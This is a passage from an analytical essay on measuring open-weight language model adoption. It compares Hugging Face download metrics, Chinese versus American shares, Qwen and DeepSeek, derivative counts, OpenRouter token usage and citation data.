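RAM corrects for a model's size and age. It scores each model separately, so a developer gains nothing by releasing dozens. It still relies on Hugging Face's download counts, so automated requests can raise a score and a company's private copies can lower it. Comparing models of similar size reduces these errors only if the errors affect the models in a size class about equally.

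The results also depend on the reference models. In the first version of the metric, Lambert divided a model's downloads by the median of the top ten, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 24 at 60 days. The later version divided by the tenth-highest total instead, and the model scored 13.68 at the same age, with the same 6.5 million downloads. The tenth-highest of ten totals can't be higher than their median, so the new formula alone couldn't have lowered the score. The score fell because Lambert and Brand had also changed the reference models. GPT-OSS 120B is exceptional in both versions, but a small difference between two scores means little unless they come from the same version.

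Counting a model's file formats together can reverse the verdict on it. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 had 335,000 downloads and a score of 0.49 at 30 days in the first version. Lambert and Brand later combined the downloads of each scored model's official versions, which gave Nemotron 1.1 million downloads and a score of 1.76. Their lists of reference models still show some compressed versions as separate entries. If the cutoffs also count them separately, the method favours developers that publish each model in several formats.

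MiniMax M2.1's score depends heavily on the class boundaries. At 229B parameters, it falls just inside the 100–250B class, where its 90-day score is 0.78. In the class above, it would have scored about 0.34 because the cutoff is more than twice as high. The 0.78 may also be too low. The 100–250B cutoff is the same at 60 and 90 days, almost certainly because of a rule that keeps the previous cutoff when the new one would be lower, which can happen because some reference models are too new to have 90 days of data. Without that rule, MiniMax M2.1 would have scored at least 0.78, and possibly more than 1.

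Growth in the whole market makes newer models look better. Tracked downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier, so a model released in 2026 had a much larger potential audience in its first month than one released in 2024. Lambert and Brand update the reference models every quarter, which removes some of this advantage but makes scores from different quarters harder to compare. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which publishes RAM scores for individual models, gives Zhipu's GLM-5.3 a score of 3.39 at seven days in September 2026, with about 410,000 downloads. GLM-5 had scored 5.93 at the same age with 362,000. If the two belong to the same size class, the number of downloads needed for a given score had roughly doubled.

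An early score can also be a poor predictor of later downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, and Lambert and Brand describe it as an underperformer. But their list of popular models shows it with 16 million by 23 May 2026, before it was 180 days old. With the cutoff still at about 1.1 million, its score would have risen from 0.59 to about 15. The paper does not explain the jump, which could reflect a late surge in use or a large number of automated requests.

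## The share held by Chinese developers

Published figures for China's share of Hugging Face downloads range from 17 to 56 per cent, mostly because they count different things. The lowest figure dates from late 2025 and the highest from 2026, so the difference could be mistaken for very fast growth. China is ahead of the United States in all of the figures.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the lowest Chinese share, 17.1 per cent of downloads of recent models, against 15.8 per cent for the US. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* credits the same paper but gives 44.2 per cent for China and 27.9 per cent for the US. Hugging Face's spring report put China at 41 per cent for the past year. daily.dev's summary of that report, *China is winning the open source AI race*, also gives the exact period and an American share of 36.5 per cent. Lambert and Brand give the highest Chinese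 share, about 56 per cent (1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads).

| Source | China | United States | Downloads counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 17.1% | 15.8% | All types of model created in the period, one download per user per model per day | August 2024 to August 2025 |
| The Decoder | 44.2% (2.7 billion) | 27.9% (1.7 billion) | All types of model in their first year, with repeats, about 6.1 billion in total | 2025 |
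| Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | Probably models less than a year old | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% (1.15 billion) | 35% (723 million) | Tracked language models of any age, with repeats, 2.04 billion in total | November 2023 to March 2026 |

The Decoder's figures are too large to have come from the paper and almost certainly come from the paper's public dashboard, which includes repeated downloads. Praas and colleagues took a similar figure, "over 45%", from that dashboard in December 2025.

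Hugging Face did not say what total its 41 per cent is a share of. Two months earlier, its *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) had described China's lead as one among models less than a year old, and the later figure most likely uses the same measure. The spring report also says that China has passed the US in "overall downloads", which is very unlikely to mean all downloads since the Hub opened. Between 2020 and September 2025, American organisations had 27.5 per cent of downloads and Chinese ones 6.3 per cent, even counting only each model's first year.

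### The design of *Economies of Open Intelligence*

The researchers combined Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025 with details of each model's size, type, licence and developer. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of its downloads.

Some details, such as how a developer trained a model, are too unreliable on the Hub to collect automatically. For these, the researchers had trained annotators label the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks by hand. Many models stayed near the top for months, so the sample contained only 2,875 different models. Together they had 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report gives the same 49.6 per cent for the top 200 models alone, which is almost certainly a misreading of this sample. Downloads are therefore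 less concentrated than the spring report suggests.

To measure concentration, the paper uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to judge how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one developer had every download, the index would be 1. Three developers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent would give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and thousands of small developers would give a value near 0.

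In 2021 the index started at about 0.6 for countries and 0.3 for developers. The paper lists the values in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since the American share of more than 60 per cent alone would put the country index above 0.36. Google, Meta and OpenAI together then had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads, mainly of models that classify text and images or turn them into embeddings.

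Downloads became much less concentrated after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, because thousands of people began to adapt it and share the results. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. Among the hand-labelled models, companies' share was 69 per cent in the years up to 2022 and 37 per cent in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

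In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time because of DeepSeek and Qwen. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds the same result whether it counts downloads from a model's first year or only its first six months. Without a time limit, old models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP remain prominent for years.

### How a model gets a nationality

Each country's share depends on how models are assigned to countries, usually by the location of the developer's headquarters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* applies this rule only to organisations. To protect privacy, it puts individuals in a separate category wherever they live, and it labels groups without a main office "international" or "online".

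Individuals and these groups had 57.6 per cent of downloads in the paper's recent year, but only 21.1 per cent in The Decoder's table. Lambert and Brand have no such category, and their totals for China, the US and Europe add up to the whole. Leaving individuals and online groups out of all three counts brings the results much closer together:

| Count | China, original | US, original | China, organisations only | US, organisations only |
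|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 17% | 16% | 40% | 37% |
| The Decoder | 44% | 28% | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | 35% | 56% | 35% |

The close match between the last two rows is partly coincidence, because The Decoder's table includes image and sound models, while Lambert and Brand's totals go back to 2023. Still, leaving out individuals and online groups is enough to raise the share from 44 to 56 per cent.

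The paper's adjusted figure remains lower, and China's lead is 3 percentage points instead of 21. Removing repeated downloads probably accounts for much of the difference. Programs that load a model many times a day often fetch it from the developer's own repository, while people who use LM Studio need to download a model only once, as Praas and colleagues point out. The paper's data also stop in August 2025, before the months when Qwen grew fastest.

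Hugging Face's figures of 41 and 36.5 per cent leave only 22.5 per cent for everyone else. The company therefore can't be treating individuals and online groups as the paper does, unless its count includes repeats. It may also credit some copies to the country of the original model. It used that rule in January for a chart of popular new models, where it gave well-known derivatives the location of the base model's developer.

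The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* adds two details to this second rule. If a model lists several parents, only the first counts, and if it lists none, the download is credited to the uploader.

The American start-up Deep Cogito, for example, released Cogito v2.1 in November 2025, and Hugging Face describes it as the leading American open-weight model at the time. The model is a fine-tuned version of China's DeepSeek-V3, so it counts as American if models are classified by the developer's headquarters but as Chinese if they are classified by base model.

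LM Studio's community account, with its converted copies of other developers' models, shows how much the rule can matter. Its 16.4 per cent of downloads in the paper's recent year all count as "international/online". Let c be the proportion of its downloads that were for Chinese models, and a the proportion for American ones. Crediting those copies to the original country would give:

China = 17.1 + 16.4c

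United States = 15.8 + 16.4a

The paper doesn't break down LM Studio's downloads by the models' country of origin. If half were for Chinese models and 30 per cent for American ones, China would lead the US by 25.3 to 20.7 per cent. If those proportions were reversed, the US would lead by 24.0 to 22.0 per cent. The narrow Chinese lead reported in the paper is therefore secure only under the headquarters rule.

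Lambert and Brand's result is much less sensitive, because their list appears to include only models that developers published themselves. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes from a Chinese company but is built on an American model, and it had only 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. Moving it from one country's total to the other's would reduce the 428 million gap by about 9 million. Some of their classifications are questionable. They list AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States, and Hugging Face, which is based in New York, under Europe. Neither has enough downloads to change the order.

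The rule matters most for very large American models. According to 华尔街见闻, most open models above 100B parameters that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-specific versions of Chinese models. Counting these versions as American ignores who did the expensive original training and considers only who published them.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the summer of 2025

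Before January 2025 most Chinese AI companies favoured closed models, according to Hugging Face, which credits DeepSeek-R1 with changing this in three ways. R1 gave other developers a reasoning model they could adapt without training a huge one themselves. Its MIT licence let them use and sell the result with very few conditions. It also convinced Chinese companies that they could compete with limited computing power. This last effect is the hardest to verify, but many more Chinese companies did start publishing models in the following months.

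Lambert and Brand divide the history of open language models into three periods. European models led after ChatGPT's release because of Mistral, American ones led after Llama 3 in 2024, and Chinese ones took over after DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Qwen3. Their totals show how quickly the last change happened:

| | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
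| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 6% |

China's share of downloads made during that year was therefore 62 per cent, compared with 56 per cent of the cumulative total. Hugging Face's figure of 41 per cent covers almost the same twelve months, so growth cannot explain why it is lower than 62 per cent. Hugging Face also counted other types of model, and probably included only new models.

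American downloads did not fall. They quadrupled, while Chinese ones rose almost twelvefold.

According to Lambert and Brand, China passed the US in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. It had taken the lead in monthly downloads earlier. China's cumulative total was 80 million behind that of the US in March 2025 and 23 million ahead at the start of August, so it gained 103 million on the US in five months, or about 21 million a month on average.

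China passed the US in the summer of 2025, but the late July date is uncertain. At 21 million a month, China would have needed about five weeks to build a lead of 23 million, which would put the change near the end of June. Over the following seven months it gained about 58 million a month. At that rate the lead would have taken only 12 days, so late July is possible if downloads had already accelerated. Lambert and Brand also changed their data source that month, from filtered records supplied by Hugging Face to their own unfiltered ones.

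The Chinese share has probably grown since March 2026. Qwen alone had 51 per cent in September by The Stochastic Parrot's count, so the combined share of all Chinese developers must have been higher.

### Qwen and the other Chinese developers

Qwen had 942.1 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models that Lambert and Brand counted by March 2026, or 82 per cent. It had more downloads than all the American developers combined. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million downloads, or 19 per cent of the remaining total, compared with 66 per cent for American models.

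DeepSeek accounts for most of that 208 million. It had 128.2 million downloads by January, and at its average monthly rate it would have reached about 155 million by March. That leaves roughly 50 million for the other Chinese developers on the list, including Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* also attributes 83 per cent of the Chinese share to DeepSeek and Qwen together, but about two-thirds of that to DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 alone had 2.8 per cent of all downloads, more than twice China's lead over the US. Without either company, China would have been behind the US on both counts.

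The growth in releases was much broader. Hugging Face reports that Baidu published nothing on the Hub in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as much as before. Hugging Face also describes how different their approaches were:

- Tencent built DeepSeek's models into its own consumer products first. From May 2025 it released more of its own, mainly for images, video and 3D.
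- ByteDance published selected models, including one for programming and one that interprets what is on a screen, while it continued to compete mainly through its apps.
- Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models even though its chief executive had criticised open source.
- Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax released Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2 within months of R1.
- Companies known for apps and consumer services, such as Xiaomi, Meituan and Bilibili, began to train and publish models as well.

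Lambert and Brand's count understates some of this activity because it leaves out image, video and 3D generators, which are Tencent's main contribution, and because most models from Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are too large to be downloaded often. But the smaller companies' low totals show that publishing more models does not by itself bring many downloads.

### Explanations for the rise

Lambert and Brand emphasise model quality as the explanation. They argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because most people choose the best open model. Their main evidence is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best Chinese open model, DeepSeek-V3, overtook the best American one there in December 2024, and China led in monthly downloads by the following spring or early summer.

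The timing fits, but this evidence, like Lambert's comparison of Artificial Analysis scores, mainly concerns large models, while most downloads go to small ones. 凤凰网, summarising Hugging Face's autumn report, puts the best open models 2 to 5 months behind comparable closed ones and lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These figures help to explain why people use open models, but not why they choose Chinese ones over American ones.

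Permissive licences are another common explanation. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, states that more than 80 per cent of Chinese models above 20B parameters have them. It gives no equivalent figure for American models, so it doesn't show that Chinese models have an advantage in licensing. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the share of downloads going to models with open-use licences fell from 58.3 per cent in 2024 to 55.1 per cent in 2025, the year in which China passed the US, which doesn't suggest a general move towards freer licences. Permissive licences probably made it easier for companies to adopt R1 and Qwen, but they don't seem to have been enough to draw users away from other models.

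The evidence for frequent releases is better. Hugging Face cites research by Choksi and colleagues in which interest in an open model peaked almost immediately after release and lasted about six weeks on average. A developer that publishes something new every few months can keep attracting attention, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did in 2025. Yet Baidu published more than 100 repositories that year without becoming a major source of downloads. Frequent releases seem to help developers whose models people already want to use.

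Meta's slowdown created an opportunity for Qwen. Llama 4 and Qwen3 both came out in April 2025, but Llama's growth then levelled off while Qwen's accelerated. Meta accounted for 476 million of the 723 million American downloads by March 2026. Avoiding a slowdown would not have been enough for Llama to close the gap with China by itself. Meta would have had to match Alibaba's growth, adding another 428 million downloads for a total of about 904 million, nearly as many as Qwen.

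American models can still attract many users when they are new and competitive. Like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had a very high RAM score, about 11 after 60 days. This suggests that the share held by Chinese developers reflects what developers released rather than a general preference for Chinese models.

### Responses in the United States and elsewhere

According to Hugging Face, many Western organisations look for alternatives before they use a Chinese model in a product. One concern is political bias. The Decoder cites a study by the American media watchdog NewsGuard in which Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60 per cent of the time. Hosting the model oneself does not remove this problem, because the model learned those answers in training.

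American companies have responded with open models of their own. OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 appeared in 2025, and the start-up Reflection AI announced plans for large open-weight models. Rai reports that Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026 as competition for developers increased.

Chip makers now publish more model repositories than the traditional AI companies. Nvidia and AMD each created more than 200 in the first seven months of 2026, far more than Google or Meta, according to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's summer study. Many of these are versions prepared for the companies' own chips, so publishing them also promotes the hardware. AMD released no original model above 100B parameters in that period.

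The largest original open models from the US were still smaller than China's. In five of those seven months, the largest new American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Small models receive most downloads, so matching China's largest releases would do little to raise the American share.

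Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks American companies share too little of their work and are building "in silos" (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Writing in August, Stan also repeats the 41 per cent figure, although it covers only the year to February.

The American government has focused on restricting access to chips and closed models. Rai writes that export controls, including a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, did not seem to be slowing Chinese competitors. Such a ban can work for a closed model because its owner can stop serving foreign customers. It would have much less effect on an open-weight model, since people who have already downloaded it can keep running it.

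Other governments want models that depend on neither country. South Korea started a national programme in mid-2025 and chose five organisations, including LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, to build competitive models. In February 2026 three South Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending page at once. That page shows current interest, not total downloads, and no South Korean model is among the 70 that Lambert and Brand ranked by size in May.

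## Downloads compared with other signs of use

It is a short step from "most downloaded" to "most used", and several accounts of the December figures took it or came close. AIBase, as Lahiri quoted it, went from download counts to "tens of thousands of real-world applications" built on Qwen. Rai treated the adoption of open models as a gauge of which technologies developers choose to build on. Written out, the argument that Qwen was the most used open family has three premises:

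1. Qwen had more downloads than any other family.
2. A download of one developer's model leads to about as much use as a download of another's.
3. Use that involves no download from Hugging Face is either small or follows the same proportions.

The counts support the first premise. The other two are assumptions, and download data cannot test them.

The "most used" family can also mean either the one used by the most people and products or the one whose models process the most text. A small model on a million laptops could have more users than a large model that serves a few busy companies, but process less text.

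### Derivatives

Derivatives, such as fine-tuned models, are better evidence than downloads that developers are building on a family, because publishing one takes more than sending a request to a server. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Mistral's share peaked at 57 per cent in December 2023. Meta's peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026.

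The 69 per cent figure is for February 2026 alone, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe a slowly growing base of 40 per cent or more from May 2025 to March 2026, so the February figure was probably unusually high.

Lambert and Brand count only models that name a tracked parent in a tag and have more than five downloads, and they leave out GGUF and MLX conversions. Spam can easily pass this filter, since a script could get 1,000 worthless uploads counted by downloading each one six times. Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in June 2024 mostly to spam. They also write that Qwen became the primary choice as a base model "as early as June 2024", yet they give Meta the lead for the second half of that year. Qwen's early lead was therefore probably spam, at least in part. Its high share since May 2025 has lasted too long to be explained by a single burst of spam.

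Missing tags have the opposite effect, because a derivative that names no parent isn't counted. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Some of the extra models are probably real derivatives with incomplete tags, and others may have the "Qwen" tag for a different reason. Missing tags would change the ranking only if uploaders forgot them more often for some families than for others, which nobody has measured.

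A count of public derivatives also misses the fine-tuned models that companies keep private. Interconnects points out that many American start-ups adapt large open models for their own products, and Cursor's Composer is the best-known case. This kind of work favours DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Qwen's lead is smaller in derivatives than in downloads. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 82,506 derivatives for Google, and its ratio for Meta implies about 58,000. Qwen had 151,448, which is 1.8 times Google's count and 2.6 times Meta's. Its downloads from January to July were nearly five times Google's and nine times Meta's. The comparison is rough because derivatives are an all-time total, which favors older families.

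Download and fine-tune counts are not independent. People usually download a model before they fine-tune it, and both counts tend to be higher for small models, which take less compute to train and run. An independent test of the download ranking needs data from outside the Hub.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service through which people and programs send requests to hundreds of models hosted by more than 60 companies. It records the number of tokens each model receives and generates, which measures use rather than downloads. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used these records in *State of AI* to total the tokens for each developer's open models from November 2024 to November 2025.

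| Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 |
| Qwen | 5.59 |
| Meta | 3.96 |
| Mistral | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | 1.65 |
| MiniMax | 1.26 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.18 |
| Moonshot AI | 0.92 |

Nvidia was outside the top ten, so it had fewer tokens than tenth-placed Google, which had 0.82 trillion. The other seven rivals from the December comparison had 26.3 trillion tokens between them, 4.7 times Qwen's total. Qwen had 59 per cent of the nine developers' downloads in December but only about 17 per cent of their tokens in the year before.

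These totals also show that the assumption of equal use per download can be badly wrong. DeepSeek had 2.6 times as many OpenRouter tokens as Qwen, while Qwen had 4 to 5.5 times as many all-time Hub downloads as DeepSeek at New Year. DeepSeek therefore had 10 to 14 times as many tokens per download as Qwen. The token and download counts don't cover exactly the same period, but even a large adjustment for this would still leave DeepSeek ahead.

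Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on the same service rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent that month and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent. That leaves 14.4 per cent for all other Chinese developers, including Qwen, so Qwen's share was less than half of DeepSeek's.

These shares cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they favour developers with one very popular model over those whose users are spread across a dozen, who can drop out of the figures entirely. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that no Llama model was still in the top ten. Qwen is the family most likely to be undercounted, because it comes in many sizes. But Qwen is also far behind DeepSeek in the table above, which includes every variant of each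 developer's models, so the ten-model limit may exaggerate the gap rather than create it.

A more serious problem is that OpenRouter's customers are not typical of open-model users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about half of all open-model tokens went on roleplay, meaning fictional characters and interactive stories, and another 15 to 20 per cent on programming. Their study could not include models that people run on their own machines. Qwen is strongest in small models, which Aubakirova and colleagues say are the ones people most often host themselves. They add that total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

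Token counts don't measure the number of users any better than downloads do. Requests about code often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, because the program sends whole files along with the question. One such request counts as much as forty 500-token exchanges. A few companies running programming agents all day can use more tokens than a large number of people who ask short questions.

Qwen did not catch up on OpenRouter in the months that followed. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), from the private research firm Sacra, estimates that in June 2026 DeepSeek's models processed about 3 trillion tokens a day, Tencent's 1.8 trillion, Xiaomi's 760 billion and Zhipu's 570 billion. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu held the top five places by weekly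 tokens, ahead of every closed model. Three of those developers are among the eight that Qwen beat in December, and Lambert had compared the downloads of two of the three, MiniMax and Zhipu, to a rounding error.

### The case of MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. Lambert and Brand found that its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from zero to 27.2 per cent by January, "without a corresponding footprint in Hugging Face downloads". They give no download total for it, but it was not among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters in their rankings from 23 May 2026. The tenth had 3.8 million downloads, so MiMo-V2-Flash had at most that many after five months. The Qwen family received as many in a day and a half in December 2025.

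A company can serve any number of customers from one downloaded copy, and Xiaomi could host its own model without downloading it from the Hub.

Anyone who wants to infer use from downloads has to explain this case. Demand for Xiaomi's models lasted, though later versions of MiMo may account for some of it. Xiaomi was still third among the Chinese developers that Sacra named in June, and one of its models was in the top five in July. A brief surge of curiosity, perhaps helped by a low price or a free trial, is not enough to explain that.

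A better defence is that one exception does not refute a general tendency, and downloads may still rise with use for most models, particularly those that people run themselves. This is reasonable, but if a model can take a quarter of a large market without showing up in the downloads, a small download total is no evidence that few people use a model. We can therefore infer very little from the low December totals for Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax about how much text their models processed.

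### Likes

A like on the Hub takes one click and records interest at a particular moment. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes in 2026, according to The AI Wire. theCUBE Research's explanation is that likes accumulate around launches, while downloads accumulate around smaller and older models that companies have already built into their systems.

The mismatch is weaker evidence about Qwen than it seems, because both lists cover every type of model on the Hub, and embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 take many of the top places by downloads. Two lists of only language models would probably overlap more.

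Even among language models, likes give a different order from downloads. DeepSeek-R1 was the most liked model on the Hub in Hugging Face's spring report, but at least 27 other language models had more downloads in May, 15 of them Qwen's. Hugging Face says that likes do "not always reflect usage". The simplest explanation for R1's place at the top by likes is the fame it gained in January 2025. Likes are the weakest of the measures here. When a reader of Interconnects questioned the use of download counts, Lambert suggested plotting likes, but only as a joke.

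### Use that leaves no trace on the Hub

That reader had raised the main objection to download counts, which is that a single download of Kimi K2 by a cloud company could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying an 8B Qwen model at home. Lambert replied that his team was working on OpenRouter data, but that downloads were still one of the best measures. By August 2026, Interconnects was publishing OpenRouter token counts next to downloads for popular models.

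Suppose a hobbyist's laptop writes 20 tokens a second for an hour a day, or 72,000 tokens. The average OpenRouter request in late 2025 had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. At that ratio, the laptop would read and write about 1.15 million tokens a day. Matching the 3 trillion tokens that DeepSeek's models processed daily on OpenRouter in June would take 2.6 million such laptops, so "thousands of hobbyists" greatly understates the number needed. But a family with hundreds of millions of downloads could have that many users, so local use of Qwen could be very large, though nobody has counted it.

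DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also sell direct access to their models, and those requests may not appear in either the Hub's or OpenRouter's figures. Alibaba has the most outlets of its own. Rai reports that it offers Qwen to business customers through its cloud platform, and Lahiri lists three consumer products built on the models: the Qwen assistant, the Quark assistant and A-Fu, a health app from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Including use through all these services might narrow or reverse DeepSeek's lead in tokens.

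Lambert and Brand say that meaningful traffic can also go through other download sites such as ModelScope, though they expect the larger trends to hold there. If Alibaba's figure of "more than" 3 billion downloads is an all-time total, subtracting Qwen's Hugging Face downloads up to the end of July leaves about 255 million. At Qwen's average rate, Hugging Face added about 140 million more in the first half of August, which leaves some 115 million, or 4 per cent of the total, for ModelScope and every other site. The number for other sites could be several times higher, because Alibaba gave only a minimum and the figures come from different counts, but most of Qwen's downloads would still have come from Hugging Face. Including ModelScope would very likely increase China's lead over the United States, since its users are mainly Chinese. Its effect on the order of Qwen and DeepSeek is unknown.

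### Evidence of deployment from 2026

The best evidence outside the Hub of Qwen's popularity comes from Runpod, which rents out computing power. *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Qwen had overtaken Llama as the language model Runpod's customers most often deployed themselves, and that hardly any of them used Llama 4. Runpod based this on records of what its customers were running, and says its infrastructure serves more than 500,000 developers and companies.

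Qwen leads in this kind of use, which OpenRouter cannot measure. But Daniels gives no percentages for Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek, and the article is partly an advertisement for the company's full report. The ranking is also based on the number of deployments, so a test server used for an afternoon may count as much as one that handles a bank's customer service. People who rent machines by the hour may be more likely to choose models that fit on a single machine.

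Many developers who use open models do not run them in production, meaning in a finished product or working system. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, conducted with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Open models had more users than closed ones, 79 per cent against 71, but only 51 per cent of those users ran open models in production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. These figures imply that about 40 per cent of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45 per cent had a closed one.

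The developers rarely blamed the models' performance, and more often mentioned the difficulty of deploying, scaling and maintaining them. The survey shows that many people who download open models are still experimenting, but it does not divide its results by family, so it can't be used to compare how often Qwen's and DeepSeek's users reach production.

AIBase's figure of "tens of thousands" of applications looks plausible. The Qwen team claimed more than 180,000 derivatives in January. If one in nine had ended up in a working application, that would make 20,000, not counting products that use Qwen unchanged. The figure implies only that Qwen is widely used, which is much easier to defend than a claim that it is the most used. But AIBase published no count of applications, so the number remains a guess.

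Scientific papers provide a third kind of evidence, because authors have to name the models they used. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for model names. One program removed false matches, such as papers about llamas the animals. Another separated models used in the research from those only mentioned, with 89 per cent accuracy in tests, and a third removed statements about using AI to write the paper. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

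Papers that used a single model family are the most useful for this purpose, because each required a choice between families. In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of these papers used an open-weight family. Qwen was used in 22 per cent, Llama in 8.6 per cent and DeepSeek in 3 per cent. Qwen therefore accounted for half of the open-weight papers and had seven times as many as DeepSeek, although DeepSeek ranked above Qwen on OpenRouter. OpenAI's closed GPT models were used in 44.2 per cent of the papers, twice Qwen's share.

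Qwen appeared in 62.1 per cent of the papers that compared several families, and GPT in 64.6 per cent. Researchers now seem to regard Qwen as a standard model to test against. Papers come out months after the research is done, so these figures may partly reflect choices made in 2025, close to the time of the December count.

### How far the measures agree

Lambert and Brand write that all available usage data are "strongly correlated" with Hub downloads and show the same trends. The evidence supports this for countries. Chinese models took the lead on both the Hub and OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, and a fault in Hugging Face's counter could not have caused both leads, because OpenRouter has different customers and measures something other than downloads.

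| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Leading developer | Qwen's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked models | To March 2026 | 56% | Qwen | 46% |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | 70% | Qwen | 69% |
| OpenRouter tokens, top ten open models | January 2026 | 72.7% | DeepSeek | At most 14.4% |
| Open-weight choices in single-family papers | January–June 2026 | 60.5% | Qwen | 49.9% |

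For developers the claim is harder to assess, because the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The published totals allow a small test with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n developers, and d as the difference between a developer's two ranks, the formula is:

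ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The order of the paper's five largest families by all-time downloads in January 2026 was Qwen, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI. The order by OpenRouter tokens for the year to November 2025 was DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders is ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

That is a fairly strong correlation, and one that is possible even when different developers lead the two rankings. But it depends on DeepSeek having just passed Mistral in downloads. If those two are put back in their November order, the coefficient falls to 0.4. Five developers are too few to establish much, and the match would probably be weaker on the token data for January 2026, when Xiaomi was second and no Llama model was in the top ten. Downloads and tokens can fairly be called correlated, but that doesn't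 justify inferring the order of developers in one from their order in the other.

The agreement about China is also limited. Dunivin estimated how likely researchers were to choose each type of model, adjusting for field and date. By June 2026, papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight family and a 15 per cent chance of using another open-weight family. For papers with no visible link to China, the chances were 9.2 and 18.5 per cent. These estimates are uncertain because information on institutions was missing for most of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. But they suggest that scientists outside China's research community who chose an open model in 2026 were twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese model as a Chinese one.
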